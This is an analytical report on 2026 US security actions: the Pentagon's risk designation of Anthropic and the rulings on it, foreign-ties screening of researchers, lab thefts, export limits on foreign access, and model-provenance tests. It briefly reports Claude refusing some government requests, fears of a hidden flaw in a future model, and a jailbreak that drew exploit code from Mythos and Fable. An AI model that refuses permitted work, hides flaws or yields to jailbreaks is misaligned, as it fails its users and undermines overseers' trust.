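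Many customers acted before they had the details. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with questions and worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Mondaq reported that contractors signed certificates that they did not use Claude, moved their internal software to other models, and removed Claude from tools for writing code and reviewing documents. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then a preliminary injunction of 26 March had blocked the measures.

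Under the FASCSA designation, some contractors must still identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop that use if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It is unclear whether these requirements cover office tasks, such as payroll, that only indirectly support a contract.

### Conduct, speech and foreign staff

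In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had risen in stages. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law did and had asked for an "approval role" in military operations. He also said it had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

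Most of these claims are about what Anthropic itself did, so this part of the case is not association screening. Each claim can be checked separately, and some look weaker once checked. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, at which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions if the Pentagon called to ask. His evidence about the operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked another software supplier a question. It isn't clear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Michael did, however, describe the contract terms accurately.

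Anthropic's speech was also its own conduct, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. A supplier who planned to corrupt the Pentagon's software would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Saboteurs may well quarrel in public less often than honest suppliers do, and if so, a public quarrel should slightly lower suspicion. Hegseth came closer to guilt by association when he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement, but he was still complaining about the company's own stance.

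Michael raised Anthropic's foreign workforce in a declaration to the California court on 17 March. This is a plain case of association screening, because it counts employees' nationality against the company without claiming that any of them did something wrong.

The workforce does not seem to have been a ground for the original decision, though the argument about it may still be correct. Michael signed the declaration two weeks after Hegseth made the designation, and the California judge, Rita Lin, classed the declaration as post-decisional. She found that the memo of 2 March was the only analysis behind the designation. In the conclusion she quotes from the memo, Michael explains how Anthropic's risk level rose and doesn't mention the workforce.

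Foreign staff would also do little to distinguish Anthropic from other American laboratories, which recruit abroad too. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and said that the difference was trust. Hegseth had drawn a similar distinction at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. If the government trusts one laboratory and distrusts another with a similar workforce, its decision rests on trust rather than on who works there.

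### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had punished the company for its speech. Anthropic had spoken on a matter of public concern, and the penalties would have deterred an ordinary person from doing the same. Trump and Hegseth had also tied the penalties to the company's attitude, with phrases such as "a master class in arrogance".

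The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised it and gave it security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

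She also cited the timing, since the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had set the deadline three days earlier and would have acted on 27 February whether the refusal or the publicity angered him. The breadth of the penalties is stronger evidence, because a buyer who only doubts a product can stop buying it and doesn't need to forbid a uniform maker from using it.

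Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She found a serious risk of error because the memo rested on what she called "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that a model on the Pentagon's systems is static and that the company can't see, alter or switch it off. To change it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter, but it learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued.

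By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the claim about sabotage in mid-operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so there was no emergency. She found that the government had offered no evidence that testing would miss any hidden flaws, though she didn't find that testing would catch them all.

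The designation also failed under Section 3252. Lin held that Congress wrote that law for adversaries who secretly corrupt a system, not for suppliers who openly insist on a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that conclusion but didn't discuss any alternatives, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. MeriTalk noted that Lin's ruling left it free to do so.

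The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business," but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier on which missions depend. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain the order to companies that had nothing to do with military systems.

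### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had hinted at its view in April, when it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

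On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic trained its models not to perform certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a weapon or defence system that depended on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

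Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so he did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he said, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" implies malice because it appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute. The majority thought the ordinary meaning was enough, and pointed out that Section 3252 is worded differently.

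The two courts defined the risk differently. Lin considered it to be an adversary who might secretly corrupt a system, and nobody had a good reason to think that Anthropic was one. Katsas considered it to be a supplier whose choices might stop a product from doing what the Pentagon wants, and Anthropic had openly said that it would restrict some uses. Under Katsas's definition, Anthropic's own terms are direct evidence, so the flag can be supported without citing the company's speech or foreign staff.

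The wider definition also covers many other suppliers. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Secretary could make a similar case against any of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, asks whether a cloud provider becomes a supply chain risk if it threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The majority might answer that the Secretary must still find a significant risk to national security. But that leaves him mostly free to choose among many eligible companies.

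The courts also described the technology differently. Lin recorded as undisputed that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both could be partly right. Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon has already installed, but it can change the next one before delivery. The refusals are weak evidence about the military version, though. In the example the government kept citing in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

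On notice, the majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly because war with Iran broke out within days of the dispute. The Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly after acting and let the company respond. The majority also treated the procedural gaps as harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The government's later conduct gives this some support, since it dropped its mistaken claim about disabling Claude but still defended the designation. But if officials can excuse a missing hearing by saying they would have ignored it, the right to a hearing protects companies only when officials are willing to listen.

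The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The judges were reviewing a narrower measure than those before Lin, and the contract dispute more easily explains a refusal to let Claude into military systems than a ban on all trade with military suppliers.

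Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

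The rulings leave the FASCSA restrictions in force and the Section 3252 designation blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same judges or the full court. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

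## Screening researchers and AI laboratory staff for foreign ties

The Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a reason to distrust the company without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Prosecutors, funding agencies and employers also screen individual scientists and engineers, looking for a foreign passport, a co-author in China or a grant from a foreign university. Foreign governments do recruit scientists and engineers, so a link may be worth following up. But links abroad are a normal part of a research career. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who works for a company that assesses research-security risks, estimates that 95% of researchers with US government funding have international connections. Even if every spy among them had such connections, finding them would raise the odds that a researcher is a spy by only about 5%.

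### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against the theft of American technology for China's benefit. One of its goals was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers, who transferred technology to China. Prosecutors usually start with a crime and look for whoever committed it, but this programme was defined by a country, and in some university cases investigators started with a researcher's links to China and then looked for an offence.

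Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, came under suspicion when an FBI agent found material online that seemed to connect him to a Chinese recruitment programme. Agents then watched him for nearly two years. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, not spying, alleging that he had hidden a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which faces legal limits on funding joint work with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

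Prosecutors dropped other cases before trial. In July 2021 they dropped charges against five visiting scientists accused of hiding ties to the Chinese military on visa forms. In January 2022 they dropped the case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had accused him of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a grant application, but later learned that the Energy Department had not required him to list them.

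The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so there is no definitive total. Navy Times reports 77 cases, which matches a count that MIT Technology Review made in late 2021 from the department's web page and court records. These cases involved about 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of them of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. Not all of the others were wrongly flagged, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

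About 30% of the 77 cases involved academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese partners or funding. Navy Times reports that often the rules did not require disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist. It also reports that prosecutors dropped nearly all their charges against ethnic Chinese scientists, and that the only professor a jury convicted was the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

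Both of those statements go too far. Several academics pleaded guilty, including Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, who was sentenced to 37 months in prison. Juries convicted two more professors in the spring of 2022, just after the initiative ended. Judges later threw out the convictions of Feng Tao of the University of Kansas. Mingqing Xiao of Southern Illinois University was convicted only of tax and bank-reporting offences.

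None of these convictions was for passing secrets to China. The university cases did poorly at finding spies and better at finding people who had concealed foreign income or posts. But concealment is much more common than spying, and forgetfulness is more common still. Shannon estimates that 75–80% of federally funded researchers have failed to report something, and that only 3–5% of the omissions are deliberate. If he is right, treating a missing disclosure as deliberate concealment would be wrong about 95–97% of the time, and treating it as a sign of espionage would be wrong even more often.

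The Biden administration ended the programme in February 2022, though it promised to pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways, according to The Wire China. Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who had reviewed the initiative, said he had found no racial prejudice in its decisions. But he thought grouping the cases under China's name had led people to believe the department applied a lower standard to anyone with Chinese ties.

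The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the months around the end of the programme. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do. According to Carnegie Endowment figures quoted in Navy Times, 87% of about 100 Chinese-origin AI scholars who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still in the country in 2025.

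The larger change may be among researchers who never come to the United States. According to an Economist tally, also quoted by Navy Times, about 30% of the China-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were still in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. China's laboratories improved greatly over those years, so American suspicion can explain only part of the rise, and nobody has measured how much.

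Some scientists have responded by cutting their foreign ties. One physics professor, who came to the United States from China, now refuses to publish with anyone who lists a Chinese affiliation, including former students. This makes the professor less likely to be flagged, but it doesn't remove any spies, and it ends some useful research.

### Documented thefts

The threat behind these screens is real. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aviation secrets. He had approached engineers at American companies by inviting them to give talks in China. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, received 14 years in prison for stealing formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. Both were China Initiative cases, and in both the prosecutors had evidence of what the defendant had done.

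The best-documented theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The first indictment counted more than 500 of them and the second more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

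While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he told Google about neither the offer nor the company. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government.

His actions exposed him. Google learned in December 2023 that he was uploading files, and an internal investigator questioned him. He said he only wanted a record of his work. That week he had a colleague scan his badge at the office to make it seem he was there, and soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. After he resigned, Google discovered that he had pitched his company to investors in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

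A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

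A background check in 2019 could not have found Ding's links to Rongshu or Zhisuan, because prosecutors date both to 2022 or later. A rule against "foreign persons" would have missed him too. He became a US permanent resident in 2021, a year before the thefts, and permanent residents are not foreign persons under US export law. A rule against Chinese citizens would have flagged him, along with every other Chinese citizen at Google. Regular questions about outside business interests might have caught him if he had answered honestly, or if someone had checked his answers.

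Around 30 September 2026, an OpenAI employee found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, according to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* Surveillance footage had shown him near the room, and he allegedly came back for the device. No court has yet tested these accusations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

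Mint's *AI national security threat* presents the cases of Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, and Ding alongside a warning from the head of Humans First, an advocacy group, about foreign nationals at AI companies. But Alfozan is also a permanent resident, so neither man was a foreign person in the legal sense.

Two cases are also weak evidence of how much riskier foreign staff are. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If that share applied to a laboratory's whole staff and background made no difference to the risk, there would still be a 49% chance that two thieves were both born or educated abroad. Measuring the difference in risk would require a list of thefts by all employees, including thefts that companies dealt with quietly.

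### Two overseers for 27,000 awards

The Pentagon funds a great deal of university research and requires the scientists to declare their outside jobs and foreign funding. In May 2025 its inspector general reported that many of these declarations had gone unchecked. Two officials were responsible for overseeing more than 27,000 research awards, and the Pentagon had not asked for more staff, according to Navy Times.

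About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal a problematic relationship. The Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency admitted that they had not done a required annual check for researchers in banned foreign recruitment programmes. These findings concern the Pentagon's record-keeping and don't show how many researchers had problematic relationships.

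In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its digital and AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to build a common database of research grants. It also ordered a year-long assessment of the damage from selected research projects, including some that a House committee had flagged partly by using AI.

Software can help with the shortage of reviewers. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who favours tighter safeguards, would use it for tedious jobs such as checking the foreign organisations that researchers declare against government blacklists. David Cattler, who used to run the agency that investigates people for security clearances, thinks research has grown so much that human reviewers need software to pick out the important cases from many repetitive alerts.

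If a researcher hasn't filed a declaration, screening software would have to rely on publication records and other public data, which show links more readily than conduct. The Pentagon's rules say that co-authorship with a scientist in China is not enough by itself to deny someone funding. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities warns that software trained on such records could repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative, whose investigators mistook co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones.

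In September 2025 the House committee alleged that the Pentagon had helped to pay for 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government, but its report contained errors. The report named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also listed a paper on transistors by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only referred to other work that the US military had funded.

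University representatives pointed out these mistakes, and the committee declined to comment. The critics did not choose these papers at random, so the two mistakes can't be used to estimate the report's error rate. An independent check of 100 randomly chosen papers would provide an estimate and take little work.

People also still have to check the flags that software raises. If the Pentagon's software flagged a hypothetical 5% of the 27,000 awards, and each flag took a day to investigate properly, the same two officials would need about three years to clear one year's 1,350 flags. If the Pentagon buys the software without hiring investigators, it will have to ignore most flags or act on them unchecked.

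The Pentagon says it does not disclose the criteria or weights behind its threat assessments, whether people or machines make them. It could publish the assessments' hit rate without revealing those criteria or weights.

### The letter of 12 June

By June 2024, Google, OpenAI and others were vetting employees and applicants more strictly for fear of Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report relayed in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The newspaper also noted worries about xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry.

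Two years later the US government imposed a much blunter rule on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Under a long-standing rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country.

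Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The trouble had begun with a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It reportedly let people use Mythos and Fable to find unknown flaws in software and write code to attack them. Amazon had raised the problem with the government, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

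A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. Under the letter's terms, a Canadian engineer trying to repair this one at Anthropic would have needed a licence, but an American criminal using it would not. One of the two provisions the department cited targets military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the danger of such use had a factual basis, but found no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

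Officials can defend the letter as an emergency measure. They believed a dangerous capability was loose, and export law gave them a power they could use the same day. That power applies by nationality, so the restriction did too. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export controls bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

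The department's authority is also in doubt. For years it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it does not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June the department lifted the Mythos 5 restriction for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In the 26 June letter, as quoted by Axios, the department credited Anthropic's "significant progress" and referred to safeguards against diversion. The quoted passages don't mention checks on individual employees or their conduct. Anthropic's foreign staff had thus lost access because of their nationality and regained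 it because of their employer's negotiations.

Before June, officials had floated a broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models, but they dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite.

Another part of the government was offering to help laboratories vet such people. About a week before the letter, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help, but doesn't specify whom the agencies should help to vet, what would count against an employee, or how the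 employee could reply.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff and protect model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The suppliers would also have to report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage, within 72 hours in the most serious cases. The bill has not passed. If it does, the incident reports could eventually show how many insiders there were and how their employers caught them, which this debate lacks data on.

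### Vetting by access

Khawam and Schnabel want laboratories to keep hiring foreign researchers and to vet them according to how much damage they could do. They would base the vetting on the "technology control plan", the written procedures that defence contractors and chip makers have long used to decide who may see controlled technology.

AI laboratories would have to adapt the plan by logging both their staff's prompts and the model's outputs. Companies in other industries log who opened a stored file, but an unreleased AI model can produce controlled information on request, for example when researchers test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

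| An employee's access | Vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Legal status, and a search of government lists |
| Queries to unreleased models, or tests of their weapons and cyber-attack abilities | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Ability to move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and questions about foreign influence and money troubles |

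The phrase "substantive contacts" comes from US arms export rules. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests technology might be diverted. Under the same rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technology, and some transfers are allowed if the employer screens for such contacts.

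This rule is much better than the June letter's. It can distinguish a Chinese engineer who secretly advises a rival company from one who doesn't. It could also have applied to Ding, since a permanent resident can have business ties as easily as a visitor.

But some of the contacts are still just associations. An engineer who phones her parents in Chengdu every Sunday has continuing contact with citizens of China. If reviewers count those calls against her, they will flag nearly every colleague who grew up there, and the rule will turn back into a nationality test. They could avoid this by asking instead about hidden contacts, money and job offers, which are rarer among innocent people.

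Licensing rules also bring nationality back into screening. Citizens of partner countries may see some controlled technology without a licence, but no general exception allows Chinese citizens to do the same, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse licences for them. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that laboratories would probably have to keep Chinese citizens away from certain tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from advanced models in general.

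The proposal is weakest in how it treats people whom reviewers flag by mistake. California law requires an employer that buys an investigative report on an applicant to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for certain jobs.

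Either change would protect sources, but it would also put the employee in much the same position as a federal worker before a loyalty board in 1950, who had to dispel a suspicion without knowing where it came from. The laboratory would not know either, so it could not tell a recommendation based on an intercepted message from one based on a mistaken translation. A reviewer with a security clearance, independent of the agency that made the recommendation, could at least look at the evidence before someone loses access.

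### When a state can coerce its citizens

Some legislators think that no amount of vetting is enough. In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar all Chinese citizens from the country's national laboratories, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). About 3,200 had received clearance to work there in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents. Two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, repeated the demand in June, when they cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, as IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports. (The two totals aren't comparable, because one person can make several visits.)

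Congress has already imposed such a ban at the three laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. It covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who are not US residents. In February 2025 about 60 foreign scientists, mostly Chinese, lost access to the campus of one of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore. They had been doing unclassified research there under strict rules. One physicist said the rules even specified which computers he or she could touch.

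The senators argue that vetting can't show how a person will respond to future pressure from China. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the government has threatened people abroad. A scientist may be honest and loyal to her employer when she is hired, and pass every check, then get a call a year later threatening her brother's job or her father's freedom. The senators also argue that the Energy Department can't properly vet thousands of people, especially when China conceals their ties to the Communist Party.

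This is a strong objection to relying on background checks alone, but it doesn't make citizenship the right test. The legal duty falls on every Chinese citizen, so it can't help distinguish the few who will steal secrets from the many who won't. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often China pressures scientists in American laboratories and how often they give in. The reports of the senators' letters contain no such figures. Ding's case doesn't help either, because prosecutors described a man pursuing his own business, and the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

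Pressure on relatives doesn't depend on the scientist's citizenship. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai is as exposed to it as a Chinese citizen with parents there, and more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. A ban on Chinese citizens would exclude the scientist with family in California but not the American with parents in Shanghai.

Laboratories can also protect themselves without predicting who will give in. They can limit how many people can copy a model's weights, require two people to approve each copy, and block or examine large uploads. These precautions work against thieves who act from fear, greed or resentment, wherever they were born. They can fail, and Ding copied files for almost a year. But Google could have caught him earlier by watching its files more closely, without learning more about his nationality.

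A scientist under pressure should also be able to tell her employer about it. If she expects to lose her job for reporting it, she has a reason to keep it secret, and the employer loses the best warning it could get.

Another drawback of a ban is that the excluded scientists will work somewhere else, possibly in China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that a leading laboratory has to attract the best people and then manage the risk. The size of the loss is uncertain. Khawam and Schnabel write that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. This seems to conflict with the Economist's finding that 68% of China-educated NeurIPS authors were in China in 2025, though the two counts probably include different people.

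### Five insiders among 5,000 staff

Suppose an AI laboratory has 5,000 staff, five of whom are insiders who will steal its secrets. A rule that looks for foreign ties flags 60% of the insiders and 20% of everyone else. It therefore flags three insiders and 999 innocent employees, and misses two insiders. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true number of insiders at any laboratory.

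The rule's likelihood ratio is 3, and by the precision formula only 0.3% of its flags are right.

Suppose the laboratory then checks the 1,002 flagged employees against independent evidence, such as records of which files they copied. The check catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 2% of innocent employees. On average, it will flag 2.4 insiders and about 20 innocent employees, so precision rises to about 11%. This level of accuracy is demanding. The polygraph in the earlier example had to fail 16% of innocent people to catch the same share of spies.

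The laboratory could also use the check without the ties rule. The last row of the table assumes that 500 people have access to the most valuable secrets and that four of the five insiders are among them.

| Method | People checked | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Insiders missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties rule alone | 0 | 3 | 999 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Ties rule, then the check | 1,002 | 2.4 | 20 | 2.6 | 11% |
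| Check everyone | 5,000 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 4% |
| Check the 500 with the most access | 500 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.8 | 24% |

Checking by access catches more insiders than checking by ties, flags half as many innocent people and requires half as many checks. This result depends on how many of the five insiders are among the 500 people with access. If only three were, the two methods would catch equally many, and if fewer than three were, checking by ties would catch more. A laboratory has some control over this number because it can decide who gets access. Insiders who can't reach the weights can't steal them, though they can still steal other things.

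The senators could answer that the check would miss people who have not yet come under pressure. Suppose the laboratory excludes everyone whom the ties rule flags. It removes three future insiders and 999 innocent employees. This does more good than harm only if one insider would do more than 333 times as much damage as wrongly excluding one employee. If the laboratory applied the rule only to the 500 jobs with the most access, it would remove 2.4 insiders and about 99 innocent people on average, and the ratio would fall to about 41. Excluding people from those jobs is much easier to defend than excluding them from the whole laboratory, particularly if the laboratory can offer the 99 innocent people other work.

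## Testing whether a model derives from a listed one

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their computer systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, train them further and sell the result under another name. An agency that has bought a chatbot from an American company therefore has to find out whether it is built on a DeepSeek model.

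A model's origin is sometimes public. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its Composer 2 product on Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. (The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't affect Composer 2.) But if a supplier conceals a model's origin or doesn't know it, the agency may have only the model's answers to examine. Researchers have designed provenance tests that estimate from those answers whether one model derives from another.

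### Lists of models by origin

A bill in Congress would go further than the DHS order and list models by country. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters announced it with a group of House members on 25 June 2025, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that reviews supply-chain risks, would have 60 days to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The White House budget office would publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. Agencies would have to consider excluding the listed AI, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence and mission-critical work.

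The bill's list covers models produced by a "foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country, currently China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. DeepSeek is a private company, so on a strict reading its models would qualify only if China itself had produced them. The sponsors surely meant to include Chinese companies, but the sentence that creates the list doesn't use the bill's separate definition of "foreign adversary entity". That definition covers Chinese companies and any company in which they own at least 20%, a much lower threshold than the 50% in the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule.

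To get a model off the list, its owner would have to certify that no foreign adversary produced or developed it and supply supporting information, much as people named in *Red Channels* had to clear themselves. The council could then remove the entry if it agreed, but the bill sets no deadline for its review.

The bill doesn't mention fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a new purpose. If an American company fine-tunes a listed Chinese model, it can argue that it produced the result, and the council can reply that a Chinese company did nearly all the work. The restriction on agencies applies to listed AI "provided by a covered foreign adversary entity", which suggests it wouldn't cover the American version. A court or regulation would have to settle the question.

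The Senate version was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2177 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two House committee chairmen were still urging Congress and the administration to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work.

The DHS order is already in force and applies to derived models. DHS issued it on 24 July 2026 under FASCSA, the law the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and published it on 20 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order's ban on purchases covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the duty to remove software also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek.

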